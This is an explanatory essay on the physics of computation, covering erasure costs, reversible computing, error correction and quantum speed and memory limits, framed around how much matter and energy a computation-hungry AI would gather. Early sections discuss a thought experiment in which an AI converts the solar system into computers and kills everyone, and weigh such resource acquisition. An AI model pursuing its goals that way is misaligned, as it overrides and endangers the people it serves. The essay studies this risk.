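# How physical limits on computation shape how much matter and energy a computation-hungry AI would seek

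## What a computation-hungry AI would need and how to measure it

Computers are physical machines, so physics limits what they can do. Some computing steps must give off heat, and a kilogram of matter can carry out only so many steps per second and hold only so much data. Physicists have studied these limits for almost a century, mostly to understand how information relates to heat. The same limits bear on how much matter and energy a very capable AI would try to gather if it wanted computation.

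A computation-hungry AI may not want as much energy as it could get, because computing could in principle use almost none. Present chips constantly discard information and give off heat as they do so, whereas a reversible computer, which can undo each of its steps, has no fixed minimum energy use per step. If engineers could build one on a large scale, an AI that wanted only to compute might have no use for a star's energy. In *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, a paper on why astronomers see no alien civilizations, Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) write that a civilization doing all its computing reversibly would seem to have no reason to collect energy, though it might still need matter to store and process information. But they add that making blank memory and correcting errors would still use energy.

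### An AI that wants computation

A computation-hungry AI advances its final goals, the ones it pursues for their own sake, mainly by computing more. The stock example comes from mathematics and may go back to Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory. In the Alignment Forum's version, *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, someone asks an AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are spaced, and the AI turns all the matter in the solar system into computers, killing everyone in the process. The material it would make is called computronium, which JoshuaFox's 2012 wiki entry *Computronium* defines as a theoretical arrangement of matter that computes as well as that amount of matter possibly can.

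The example is now out of date, because on 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's AI model Claude, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, as Williams (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later. Settling one conjecture is a goal that can be completed, and this one took existing computers and, by astronomical standards, little computation. The thought experiment still applies, since an AI with a different conjecture, or one that kept seeking more certainty about this one, might behave worse.

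The goal of running as many simulated minds as possible has no such stopping point, because another processor can always run more. Sandberg and colleagues give nearly the same example, arguing that if happiness is what matters, resources should be used to produce as many very happy minds as possible.

A third goal, predicting something as well as possible, falls between the first two. An AI that must forecast the weather a month ahead can always run a finer simulation, but each refinement will probably improve the forecast less than the one before it. Part of the error also comes from gaps in the measurements, which more computation can't fill.

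Many goals benefit from computation even though computation isn't the goal itself. According to JoshuaFox, more computers help with such goals as long as they don't take up matter, time or effort that the goal could put to better use. An AI that makes paperclips needs processors for planning and steel for the clips, and at some point the two compete. A computation-hungry AI faces no such conflict because computation is its goal, so it is the clearest case for asking what physics alone implies. Sandberg and colleagues assume more broadly that nearly all goals benefit from more resources, but that is a premise about goals and needs its own defence.

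### Energy, cooling and matter

A computation-hungry AI needs energy that can do the work of driving its machine's switches and moving its signals. The joule is the unit for an amount of energy, and one joule is roughly the work of lifting an apple by one metre. The watt is the unit for the rate at which energy is supplied or used, and one watt is one joule per second.

It also needs somewhere to put its waste heat. A computer does not make energy disappear: nearly every joule that enters as electricity or sunlight leaves again as heat, and if the heat cannot leave, the machine warms up until it fails. On Earth, air and water carry the heat away. In space the only large-scale means is a radiator, a surface that sheds heat as infrared light. An AI that caught the whole output of a star would have to shed the whole output of a star, as Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of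 Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, points out for any technology on that scale. (A Dyson sphere is a swarm of collectors around a star that captures most or all of its light.)

The third resource is matter, for the processors, memory, collectors and radiators. Wright estimates that a shell one centimetre thick around the Sun, at the Earth's distance from it, would take roughly the mass of the Earth. By comparison, all the solar panels that people have put into orbit so far have a total area of about a tenth of a square kilometre. Sandberg and colleagues list matter as something to store information in, to process information with or, "in a pinch", to convert into energy, though the AI could no longer compute with any matter it converted entirely into energy.

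### One particle in a box

A thought experiment that the physicist Leo Szilard devised in 1929 helps explain the quantities that are less familiar than joules and kilograms, especially entropy. In it, a closed box in an ordinary room holds a single gas particle. Whenever the particle hits a wall, it bounces off at a speed typical of the wall's temperature. Absolute temperature is measured in kelvins, starting from the lowest temperature possible. A room is at about 300 kelvins, and the background radiation that fills space is at about 3. A gas's absolute temperature is proportional to the average energy of its particles' motion, so a particle in a 300-kelvin box has on average a hundred times as much energy of motion as one in a 3-kelvin box.

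Sliding a partition into the middle of the box leaves the particle on the left or the right with equal probability. A bit is the amount of information needed to decide between two equally likely possibilities (Lutz and Ciliberto, 2015, *Information*), so the box can store one bit if left stands for 0 and right for 1.

Entropy measures how many microscopic states a system could be in. Its value in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of equally likely states. The particle's side therefore contributes one bit if both sides are equally likely, and zero if the AI knows which side the particle is on. The particle's exact position and speed also contribute entropy, but the amount is the same for either half, so it cancels in the comparison. Physicists usually state entropy in joules per kelvin. One bit equals k ln 2, or about 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, where k is Boltzmann's constant and ln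 2 is about 0.69.

Physicists have long disagreed about whether missing information and thermodynamic entropy are the same thing. Konstantin Likharev, in Physics LibreTexts' *Maxwell's Demon, information, and computing*, grants that some physicists remain uneasy about equating them, but knows of no proposed experiment to tell them apart. Parrondo (2023), in *Thermodynamics of Information*, is more cautious, writing that the two differ in general because the uncertainty about a perfectly tracked isolated system never grows, while thermodynamic entropy does. They agree for an observer who cannot follow the correlations between a system and its surroundings and who knows only the average energy of those surroundings. Those conditions seem to hold comfortably for a machine that sheds its heat into the sky.

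Suppose the AI knows the particle is on the left and lets the partition slide like a piston. The particle's collisions push the partition to the right, which lifts a tiny weight. The particle loses a little energy with each push and regains it from the warm walls, so its average energy is the same at the end as at the start. Heat from the room has become work. But the particle can now move through the whole box, so the AI no longer knows which half it is in and has lost one bit of information. Parrondo shows that the most work the AI can get this way is kT ln 2, where T is the absolute temperature, or about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. If the AI didn't know which side the particle was on, it couldn't tell which way to let the partition move, and on average it would gain nothing.

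The AI used free energy, the part of a system's energy that can become work in given surroundings. It is defined as F = E − TS, where E is energy and S is entropy. In the box, E stayed the same and S rose by one bit, so F fell by kT ln 2, which equals the work done on the weight. This is also the Landauer limit, the least heat that erasing a random bit gives off. Leaving out the AI's record of which side the particle was on would make the box look like a perpetual motion machine, so the calculation must include that record too. Physicists still study how to do this, and *Coarse-grained entropy balance of the Szilard engine* (2025) is a recent example.

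Negentropy is the difference between the maximum entropy a system could have and the entropy it has. A box containing one particle has one bit of negentropy if we know which half the particle is in. Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, a reply to Sandberg and colleagues, describe how a machine can use that bit to reset memory. The machine swaps a random memory bit with the particle's position. The memory then has a known value and can be reused, but we no longer know which half the particle is in. The swap moves entropy from the memory to the box and need not use any energy.

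| | AI knows the side | AI does not know the side |
|---|---|---|
| Average energy of the particle | the same | the same |
| Entropy (side only) | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Negentropy | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Most work available at 300 kelvins | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules | none |
| Most work available at 3 kelvins | 2.9 × 10⁻²³ joules | none |

The last two rows are important because the free energy of the box depends on the temperature around it, while its negentropy is one bit at any temperature. Bennett and colleagues distinguish a bath from a reservoir. A bath is surroundings so large that absorbing heat does not change their temperature, like the room or the background radiation of space. A reservoir is a finite store that the AI controls and can use up, like the box. They object that the earlier paper by Sandberg and colleagues treats all the energy of a reservoir as if it were free energy. The disagreement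 over whether to compute now or wait for a colder universe is largely about this objection.

Cooling also matters because it removes entropy. Nothing can destroy entropy, so whatever entropy a machine takes in or produces must either build up inside it or leave with the waste heat. As Wright explains, heat Q at temperature T carries entropy Q/T, so a joule of heat carries a hundred times as much entropy at 3 kelvins as at 300. A cold radiator therefore removes more entropy per joule, but it sheds far fewer joules per second from each square metre, which makes surface area valuable.

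### How fast, how much and how much more

"More computation" can mean more operations per second or more operations over the whole future. A reservoir holding 10¹⁵ joules of free energy can run a one-watt machine for about 30 million years or a one-gigawatt machine for eleven and a half days. If each operation uses the same amount of energy on both machines, they perform the same total number of operations, but the one-gigawatt machine performs them a billion times faster. If slower operations use less energy, as Bennett and colleagues expect for machines that lose energy to something like friction, the one-watt machine performs more operations in total.

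Which of the two an AI should care about depends on its goal. A forecast of next week's storm is useless if it arrives after the storm, so the rate of computation matters. The rate may not matter to simulated minds. Sandberg and colleagues note that a civilization whose subjective time scales with its computing speed would not notice that it was running slowly. They add that it also matters how well the work divides. Separate happy minds can run in parallel across vast distances, but a calculation that must update one global state before each new step has to wait for signals to cross the whole machine.

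A computer's efficiency links the two measures. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) expresses efficiency in floating-point operations per joule, where a floating-point operation is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication. Multiplying efficiency by power in watts gives the number of operations per second, and multiplying it by energy in joules gives the total number of operations.

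An average of this sort does not measure a resource's marginal product, which is the extra computation the AI would get from one more unit of that resource with the others held fixed. If a machine's radiators are already shedding all the heat they can, it cannot use another watt of sunlight, so the marginal product of energy is zero. Another square metre of radiator, however, might add a lot of computation. Once the machine has that radiator, its computation may be limited by a shortage of processors instead.

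Marginal value is the extra satisfaction of the AI's goals from one more unit. If C is the amount of computation and U measures how well the goals are satisfied, then for energy E

marginal value = (change in U per unit of C) × (change in C per unit of E).

The AI's goals determine the first factor, and physics and engineering determine the second. An AI that wanted one proof and already has it gains nothing from another joule, even if that joule could power 10²⁰ operations. An AI that wants to run as many simulated minds as possible may value its last joule as much as its first. Sandberg and colleagues mention an intermediate case, a civilization with a bounded utility function, meaning a limit to how satisfied it can be, which might stay home and use local supplies. Neither factor includes what it takes to fetch the resource, which an AI would have to weigh against the gain.

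### What kinds of evidence there are

The firmest claims about such an AI are bounds proved from general laws, such as the second law of thermodynamics, by which total entropy never falls. A proved bound covers even machines nobody has thought of yet, but it doesn't show that any machine can come close to it, and it is only as reliable as its premises. Owen Maroney, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Information Processing and Thermodynamic Entropy*, observes that trying to decide whether a computing step has thermodynamic consequences purely because of its logic has raised many open questions in the foundations of the subject. The statistician Cosma Shalizi lists possible limits on erasure, storage and speed in his online notebook *Physics of Computation and Information* (2001), but is "not quite sure" about the one on speed.

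Laboratory measurements can test the bounds on real objects. Lutz and Ciliberto describe how groups in Tokyo and Lyon carried out the old thought experiments, using a microscopic bead in laser light as the particle. Such an experiment could expose a false bound, and it can show how close one carefully handled bit comes to the bound, but not that billions of bits together would do as well at a useful speed. Measurements of circuits that engineers have built come closer to answering that, provided they count the energy used by the power supply and by the clock signal that keeps the parts in step. If such a circuit performs poorly, though, the cause may be its design rather than a physical limit.

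Data on current hardware are plentiful, but relating them to physical limits takes guesswork. Davidson and colleagues have to assume how many bits one arithmetic operation erases. They estimate about ten for 8-bit numbers, because the operation turns two numbers into one, and they allow a little extra for the intermediate steps. They call their work a rough research note.

No machine the size of a planetary orbit exists to be measured, so we have to rely on calculation. Freeman Dyson, the physicist Dyson spheres are named after, described his own schemes as an existence proof, meaning that if crude methods that obey known physics would work, the project is possible, whatever methods a real builder might prefer. Wright uses the same standard. Besides showing that something is possible in this sense, a model can expose hidden assumptions. Bennett and colleagues found no explicit model in the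 paper they were criticising, so they built one and traced the disputed conclusion to an assumption about where a civilization can put its entropy.

Arguments about an AI's goals have the least evidence behind them. Nobody has observed an AI that controls a solar system, so anyone making such an argument has to assume a goal and work out what would serve it. A small change in the assumed goal can matter more than any refinement of the physics. For example, an AI that wants to prove one theorem might stop at a single data centre, while an AI with identical machines that wants to prove every theorem it can might keep expanding.

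## What theory proves about the energy cost of erasing information

Better engineering could remove most of the causes of heat in present computers. Erasing information is an exception, because the second law of thermodynamics implies that any machine must give off a minimum amount of heat when it does this. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, proposed this minimum in 1961 and thought that useful computers would have to give off at least that much heat at almost every step. Most physicists still accept the minimum, but in 1973 his IBM colleague Charles Bennett showed that a computer with enough time and memory can avoid most erasures.

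### From the second law to kT ln 2

Suppose a memory holds N random bits and a machine resets all of them to 0. Each bit was equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the memory starts with N bits of entropy, or Nk ln 2 in joules per kelvin, and ends with none. Total entropy can't fall, so something else must gain at least Nk ln 2. Bennett and colleagues work through the case in which only a bath can take it. A bath already has the most entropy possible for its energy, so it can gain more only by absorbing heat Q, which brings in entropy Q/T. Therefore

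Q ≥ NkT ln 2.

The machine must draw at least this much work from a battery or other supply. The minimum for one bit is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 kelvins and a hundredth of that at 3 kelvins. Erasing a terabyte of random data at room temperature could in principle take as little as 23 billionths of a joule.

The same limit can be proved by contradiction, and *Landauer Defended* (Ladyman and Robertson, 2013) supports a proof of this kind. In each round, a machine with the one-particle box gains kT ln 2 of work and must then erase its record of which side the particle was on. If erasure took less than kT ln 2 of work, each round would turn heat from the room into work with no other effect, which would break the second law.

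Myrvold (2020), in *Shakin' All Over*, proved a more detailed version from statistical mechanics, the theory that explains heat by the motion of particles, so he didn't have to assume the second law. His premises are that the bath starts in thermal equilibrium, that the memory starts out uncorrelated with it, and that any other equipment ends in the state it began in. For a bit whose two states have the same energy and the same internal entropy, let Q₀ be the average heat from erasing a 0 and Q₁ the average heat from erasing a 1. His theorem then gives

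e^(−Q₀/kT) + e^(−Q₁/kT) ≤ 1.

If erasing a 0 and erasing a 1 release equal heat, each must release at least kT ln 2. A machine can release less heat when erasing 0s, but then it must release more when erasing 1s. With Q₀ at 0.105 kT, for example, Q₁ must be at least 2.3 kT. If nine-tenths of the bits are 0s, the average heat can then be as low as 47% of the Landauer limit. Resetting a bit that is certain to be 0 need not release any heat.

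Erasing a random bit need not waste energy, since it only moves entropy from the memory to the surroundings. A machine can absorb kT ln 2 of heat while it randomises a blank bit and give the same heat back when it erases the bit (Condon, Doty and colleagues, 2026, *The Thermodynamic Complexity of Circuits*). But the bits inside a computer are seldom random, because they follow from its inputs. Erasing such a bit adds entropy to the surroundings without removing any from the data (Bennett, 2003, *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon*). Reversible computing avoids this waste.

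### Computing without erasing

Ordinary logic often discards information. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both of its inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from 00, 01 or 10. Two random inputs have two bits of entropy and the output has 0.81, so a gate that discards its inputs loses 1.19 bits and must give off at least 3.4 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat at 300 kelvins. A program can also lose information by merging two branches. If it can reach the same instruction from two places and keeps no record of which one it came from, nobody can run it backwards. Bennett found a merger of this kind in a scheme by the philosophers John Earman and John Norton that seemed to erase a bit without giving off heat.

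Bennett's 1973 method makes any computation reversible if the machine keeps its input. The machine computes forwards and saves its intermediate results. It then copies the answer into blank memory and runs the computation backwards, which returns the memory used for intermediate results to blank. Copying into blank memory erases nothing, because subtracting the original from the copy would undo it. Yves Lecerf had published a similar method in 1963, but did not consider what it meant for physical machines.

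The Toffoli gate, which the computer scientist Tommaso Toffoli introduced, is a reversible substitute for AND. It acts on three bits and flips the third if the first two are both 1. Applying it twice restores all three, so it never loses information. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two. The table shows how Bennett's method computes the AND of three input bits, a, b and c, when all three are 1.

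| Step | Scratch bit 1 | Scratch bit 2 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1. Flip scratch bit 1 if a and b are both 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Flip scratch bit 2 if c and scratch bit 1 are both 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3. Copy scratch bit 2 into the answer | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4. Repeat step 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5. Repeat step 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The inputs never change, and both scratch bits end blank for the next calculation. With random inputs, erasing the scratch bits one at a time after step 3 would have given off at least 3.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat at 300 kelvins.

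Reversible logic only helps if some physical mechanism can carry it out with little friction. Bennett cites two idealised ones. In the billiard-ball computer of Edward Fredkin and Toffoli, hard spheres perform the logic by colliding, at constant speed and with no loss of energy, but the machine must be perfectly isolated from noise. A Brownian computer instead uses thermal noise, which moves it back and forth along its sequence of states, while a weak push makes it drift forwards. The heat released per step approaches zero as the push weakens and the machine slows. Condon and colleagues explain that with no push, a computation of t steps takes about t² random steps.

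### The price in time and memory

The 1973 method only roughly doubles the number of steps, but the saved results can take up an enormous amount of memory. A program that runs for 10¹⁵ steps in one gigabyte would need 125,000 gigabytes to save one bit per step.

In 1989 Bennett published a method that uses less of that memory but takes more time. It divides the computation into segments and saves a checkpoint, a full copy of the working memory, at the end of each. The machine can remove a checkpoint without erasing it by recomputing it from the previous one and subtracting the result. To move forward two segments, the machine computes checkpoint 1, computes checkpoint 2 from it, then reruns the first segment to remove checkpoint 1. This takes three segment runs instead of two and leaves only checkpoint 2.

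The machine can treat this pair as one long segment and repeat the trick, covering four segments in nine runs, eight in 27, and so on. It can also work in larger groups. With groups of k and n levels of grouping, it covers kⁿ segments in (2k − 1)ⁿ runs and never holds more than n(k − 1) + 1 checkpoints. A computation of 1,024 segments gives these choices:

| Group size | Segment runs | Most checkpoints held at once |
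|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 2,047 | 1,024 |
| 32 | 3,969 | 63 |
| 4 | 16,807 | 16 |
| 2 | 59,049 | 11 |

The first row is the 1973 method, which keeps everything until the end. For long computations with large enough groups, the running time grows as t^(1+ε), with ε as small as the designer likes, while the memory grows only with the logarithm of t. Condon and colleagues write that nobody knows whether every computation can be made reversible with only a constant-factor increase in both time and memory. The best known methods increase at least one of them by more than a constant factor.

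These overheads apply to converting an arbitrary program, and particular programs may have smaller ones. *The Thermodynamic Costs of Simple Linear Regression* (D'Ambrosia, Daniels and colleagues, 2026) mentions existing reversible algorithms for fitting a line to data and for stochastic gradient descent, the method behind most neural-network training. In general, though, a computation-hungry AI that wanted to save energy by computing reversibly would need more matter for memory, more time, or both. Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how its computation scales with power and mass.

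### What a reversible computer still has to erase

Bennett's method leaves the input in memory, and a machine that processes one input after another will eventually have to overwrite the old ones. The machine can sometimes work out the input from the answer and subtract it from the stored copy. This fails if several inputs give the same answer, and it fails in practice for one-way functions, which are easy to compute but too hard to invert. D'Ambrosia and colleagues calculate the minimum energy needed by a machine that fits a line to data, keeps the slope and erases the data. It is kT ln 2 times the difference, in bits, between the entropy of the inputs and the entropy of the output, and nearly all of it comes from the data points. For a million points with 40 bits of entropy each, the minimum is about 10⁻¹³ joules at 300 kelvins.

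An AI pursuing certain computation-hungry goals would hardly run into this problem. If it were searching for a proof, it could generate candidates by counting upwards, and because counting is reversible, it would have no old inputs to discard. But an AI running minds that keep receiving new information from outside would continually have old inputs to discard.

Erasure is harder to avoid when a machine corrects errors. Suppose a machine stores a bit as three copies, 000 or 111, and heat flips the middle copy. The machine can compare the first copy with the second and the second with the third, write both results into blank bits, and use them to flip the middle copy back. The two results then remain in memory. Comparing the copies again won't clear them, because the copies now agree, and nothing else in the machine records the flip. The machine has to erase the results or move their entropy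 somewhere else.

The energy needed to correct errors depends mainly on the error rate. A machine that performs 10²⁰ operations per second at 300 kelvins and makes one error in every 10¹⁵ operations would make 100,000 errors per second. Recording which operation failed takes about 50 bits, so the machine would have to erase about five million bits per second, which needs at least 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁴ watts. Erasing one bit at every operation would need 0.29 watts, about 20 trillion times as much. With one error in every thousand operations, that ratio would fall to about 90. Real error correction would probably take more energy than these minimums, because a machine has to check the good bits along with the bad ones and may not be able to compress the results as well.

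Bennett wrote in 2003 that the thermodynamics of error correction appeared to be "in its infancy". He had analysed one simple case, a copying system modelled on the enzymes that proofread DNA, in which copying with fewer errors released more heat. *Thermodynamic characterization of message-passing* (2026) applied newer bounds on wasted entropy to the decoders that correct errors in transmitted data. No general law yet gives the lowest error rate that a machine of a given size and speed could reach.

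Preparing new memory also takes energy, as Sandberg and colleagues noted. Matter that an AI has just collected is in an unknown arrangement, and the AI must clear it before storing data in it. Clearing 10³⁰ random bits at 300 kelvins takes at least 2.9 billion joules, or about 800 kilowatt-hours. The AI needs to do this only once if it uncomputes its scratch work, because it can then reuse the memory indefinitely. A good reversible computer could therefore use very little energy compared with the amount of computing it does, but it would still need some, and its energy use would grow with the number of errors and discarded inputs.

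### Paying with something other than energy

Erased entropy can go somewhere other than into a bath as heat, which is where the derivation of the Landauer limit assumed it goes. An electron or an atomic nucleus acts as a tiny magnet, called a spin, that can point up or down, and without a magnetic field both directions have the same energy. Suppose an AI has a store of spins that all point up. Each spin can play the same role as the particle in the box, so the AI can erase one random memory bit at any temperature by swapping it with a spin.

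Sandberg and colleagues accepted that a store of aligned spins could be used instead of energy to erase information, but thought that making one would usually take work, unless the AI found one in nature. A rough calculation suggests they were right to treat energy as the main resource. A gram of hydrogen has about 6 × 10²³ nuclei and could absorb one bit per nucleus if all their spins were aligned. Erasing as many bits with energy would take about 1,700 joules at 300 kelvins, which is a tenth of the energy in a gram of sugar, and only 17 joules at 3 kelvins. Aligned spins would therefore be a bulky substitute for energy, and an AI with any decent source of free energy would have little reason to gather matter for them.

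### Costs above the Landauer limit

A real machine can waste entropy even where the Landauer limit is zero. Entropy production measures this waste, and for a machine that sheds heat Q into a bath it equals

entropy production = Q/T − (entropy lost by the machine).

An ideal erasure of random bits wastes no energy beyond the minimum of kT ln 2 per bit. One reason real erasures may waste energy is mismatch cost, which arises when the data differ from those that suit the hardware best. If nine-tenths of the bits in a memory are 0s, an ideal eraser designed for that mixture gives off an average of 0.47 times kT ln 2 per bit, whereas one designed for equal numbers of 0s and 1s gives off the full kT ln 2 and so wastes the difference. Condon and colleagues show that finding the best settings for every gate in a circuit is computationally intractable in general, though a designer can come close by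 running sample inputs through the circuit and counting how often each gate receives each input.

Computers also waste energy because each part works without access to the information in other parts. Condon and colleagues illustrate this with three people. Eve sends copies of a random bit to Alice and Bob, who can't communicate, and Alice must erase hers. Bob still has the bit, so no information is lost overall, and Alice could clear her copy without dissipating energy if she could compare it with his. Because she can't, she must dissipate the energy required to erase a full bit.

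The layout of a circuit therefore matters. Condon and colleagues compare two circuits that find the AND of n random bits and then erase everything except the answer. A tree combines the bits in pairs, then the results in pairs, and finishes in about log₂ n rounds. A chain takes in one bit at a time and needs about n rounds. The tree wastes entropy in proportion to n, while the chain's waste stays below a fixed amount however long the chain is. Half of the tree's gates take in fresh bits, and each produces an uncertain result that the circuit must later erase separately. The chain's running result is almost certainly 0 after the first few bits, so erasing it wastes almost no entropy. With 1,024 inputs, the tree wastes about 500 bits of entropy and the chain about two, but the chain takes about a hundred times as many rounds.

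*Minimax entropy production for arbitrary processes* (2026) analyzes the worst case, in which the designer must choose the hardware before knowing how likely each input is. For deterministic logic, the smallest waste the designer can guarantee is k times the logarithm of the largest number of inputs that share an output. An AND gate gives 0 for three of its four possible inputs, so a tree of AND gates with 2^d inputs wastes about 2^d k log 3 when each gate works separately. A single device that computed the whole function in one operation would waste about 2^d k log 2, or 37% less.

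Good design can sometimes eliminate such waste. Condon and colleagues describe a sorting circuit that produces no entropy if every input order is equally likely. But their designs show only what the second law allows, because they assume that engineers could build any gate it permits and run it infinitely slowly.

Computer engineer Michael Frank's theory of generalized reversible computing loosens the requirements for reversible hardware. A Toffoli gate is reversible for all eight combinations of its three input bits. If the rest of the circuit guarantees that the third bit is always blank, only four of those combinations occur, and a simpler gate that handles those four correctly is enough. According to Frank's central theorem, a deterministic operation can avoid ejecting entropy from the computer's data exactly when it is reversible on the inputs that actually occur. *A Compositional Account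 of Generalized Reversible Computing* (Chanavat and Srinivasan, 2025) restates this theorem for circuits made of many parts.

### Objections to Landauer's principle

John Norton, a philosopher of physics at the University of Pittsburgh, has argued for decades that the whole subject rests on mistakes. He and Earman object, for example, that anyone who derives Landauer's principle from the second law can't use it as independent support for that law. Bennett concedes this but defends the principle as a teaching aid. The circularity doesn't affect how much energy an AI needs, because the bound holds as long as the second law does.

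Norton (2025), in *Too Good to be True*, argues that the usual entropy formula applies to systems that move among their states, as a gas particle does. A stored bit stays in one state, so in his view our uncertainty about its value isn't thermodynamic entropy. He adds that every known procedure for erasing a bit with two equivalent states produces k ln 2 of entropy, regardless of the probabilities of 0 and 1. Myrvold's inequality seems to avoid the first argument because it limits the heat for each starting value without referring to the values' probabilities. Myrvold's paper also describes a procedure that appears to answer the second. The machine slowly applies a field to the particle in the box until, without the partition, the particle would spend nine-tenths of its time on the left. It then removes the partition, and nothing is wasted if nine-tenths of the stored bits started on the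 left.

Norton's most serious objection is about fluctuations, the random jolts that heat gives to anything small. *The End of the Thermodynamics of Computation* (Norton 2013) argues that a molecular-scale process close to equilibrium is as likely to slip back as to go forward. To favour completion, the machine must create entropy. If it creates entropy ΔS, the odds of finding the step finished are e^(ΔS/k) to 1. Creating k ln 2 gives odds of only 2 to 1. Odds of 20 to 1 take 3k, about four times the Landauer limit, and 25k gives odds of 72 billion to 1. Cooling the machine lowers the energy required but not the entropy. If every logical step had to create this much entropy, making the logic reversible would save rather little energy.

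Ladyman and Robertson (2014), in *Going Round in Circles*, question the premise that a step has to happen through a spontaneous fluctuation. In Myrvold's analysis, outside equipment drives the step by slowly changing a field. The particle may still fluctuate widely, but the average heat over a full cycle can be made as small as one likes by changing the field slowly enough. His calculation leaves out the equipment that produces the field, and the dissipation Norton describes may occur there. Myrvold and Norton (2023) concluded in a joint note, *On Norton's "…Shook…" and Myrvold's "Shakin' …"*, that their analyses are compatible. Norton nevertheless wrote in 2025 that the neglect of fluctuations "remains troublesome" in recent work, citing Myrvold's paper as an example.

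The energy a computation-hungry AI must dissipate to overcome fluctuations depends on how many separately driven steps its machine needs. If one clock signal moves a billion gates at once, it may have to overcome fluctuations only once for all of them, and 25k of entropy shared among a billion gates is negligible. Norton describes a Brownian computer as turning the whole computation into one long, slow step, and he compares its wandering to a gas expanding freely. On that comparison, a computation of 10²⁰ steps would create roughly 50k of entropy in total, including the entropy created by trapping the machine in its final state, but without a push it would need about 10⁴⁰ steps of wandering to finish. Even if Norton is right about fluctuations, his argument doesn't show that every logical operation must dissipate a fixed amount of energy, though an AI that wanted quick answers from many independently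 driven parts would have to use much more energy than one that could wait.

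## What theory proves about the speed and memory of matter

A perfect reversible computer would give off no heat, but its speed and memory would still be finite. Quantum mechanics limits how quickly a machine with a given energy can change, and the number of states its matter can be in limits how much data it can store. Both limits rise with mass, so an AI could want more matter even if it had no use for more power.

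### How energy limits speed

In 1962 the mathematician Hans Bremermann conjectured that no machine or living thing could process more than 2 × 10⁴⁷ bits per second per gram of its mass. He reasoned that a computer of mass m has at most mc² of energy with which to represent data, where c is the speed of light. He took Heisenberg's uncertainty principle to mean that measuring an energy within a time Δt leaves it uncertain by at least h/Δt, where h is Planck's constant. This would limit the computer to mc²/h bits per second, or about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ for a kilogram.

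Bremermann used his limit to argue that brute force would never solve certain problems. Chess has about 10¹²⁰ possible sequences of moves, and a computer with the mass of the Earth, running at his limit, would need about 4 × 10³⁷ years to list them. In searches like this, each extra yes-or-no choice doubles the number of candidates, so an AI that multiplied its mass by a thousand could handle only ten more choices in the same time.

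The derivation had a flaw. Lloyd (2000), in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, explains that the uncertainty principle allows an energy to be measured precisely in a short time. The principle instead limits how soon a system can reach a distinguishable state, meaning one that a measurement can always tell apart from its starting state.

Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution* (1998), put the idea on a firmer footing. They proved that a system with average energy E above its lowest possible energy needs at least a time

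t = πħ/2E

to reach a distinguishable state, where ħ is h/2π. Earlier theorems had used the spread of the system's energy instead of its average. Since a system can have a huge spread with a modest average, those theorems left open whether a machine with little energy could run as fast as it liked.

In the proof, a quantum state combines energy levels Eₙ with weights pₙ that add up to 1, and each level's contribution turns like a clock hand at a speed proportional to its energy. The state becomes distinguishable from the original at a time t when the weighted hands cancel out, so the weighted averages of cos(Eₙt/ħ) and sin(Eₙt/ħ) are both zero. For any x ≥ 0, cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x). Substituting Eₙt/ħ for x and averaging over the levels gives 0 ≥ 1 − 2Et/πħ, where E is the average energy, so t must be at least πħ/2E.

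A system that flips back and forth between two states can therefore make at most 4E/h changes per second. A system that passes through a long sequence of different states can make at most half that many, so Margolus and Levitin conclude that adding a joule to a computer can't speed it up by more than about 3 × 10³³ operations per second. Dividing the energy among more gates doesn't help, because each gate then runs proportionately slower.

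Real machines will fall short of even this limit. *Systems that saturate the Margolus-Levitin quantum speed limit* (2025) identifies every system that reaches the limit exactly. No system with some chance of being in each of its possible states is among them, and heat puts ordinary objects in that condition.

### How much matter can store

A system's maximum memory equals the greatest entropy it could have, measured in bits. A working computer has far less entropy than this because it must be in a known state.

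The maximum memory of radiation with energy E in a volume V grows as E^(3/4) × V^(1/4). Doubling the energy alone multiplies the maximum memory by 1.7, while doubling the volume alone multiplies it by only 1.2. Doubling both doubles it, as expected for two identical machines side by side.

The physicist Jacob Bekenstein found a more general limit in 1981. A sphere of radius R that contains energy E can hold at most

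2πRE/(ħc ln 2) bits.

He reached it by considering what happens when an object falls into a black hole. The black hole's entropy increases by an amount that depends on the object's energy and size. If the object contained more entropy than that, total entropy would fall, violating the second law. The argument assumes that the second law covers black holes, whereas Margolus and Levitin needed only standard quantum mechanics.

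The Bekenstein bound for a kilogram in a one-litre sphere is about 1.6 × 10⁴² bits. That is nearly a hundred billion times what the same energy could store as radiation, so for anything less dense than a black hole, the entropy of the material usually sets the limit on memory.

### Lloyd's one-kilogram computer

Lloyd applied these limits to what he called the ultimate laptop, a one-kilogram, one-litre computer. Its mass is equivalent to 9 × 10¹⁶ joules. At 4E/h, it could perform 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second, and its memory could hold about 2 × 10³¹ bits.

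No solid object could reach these limits. To compute at that speed, the machine must use all of its energy for the computation, leaving none locked up in atoms. To hold that much memory, it must let the energy take any arrangement that fits in the litre, and almost all of those arrangements look like very hot radiation. Lloyd calculates a temperature of 5.87 × 10⁸ kelvins, close to the point where the radiation starts to produce electrons and their antiparticles. Someone who knew the exact state of this plasma could in principle follow the computation, but to anyone else it would look like a thermonuclear explosion.

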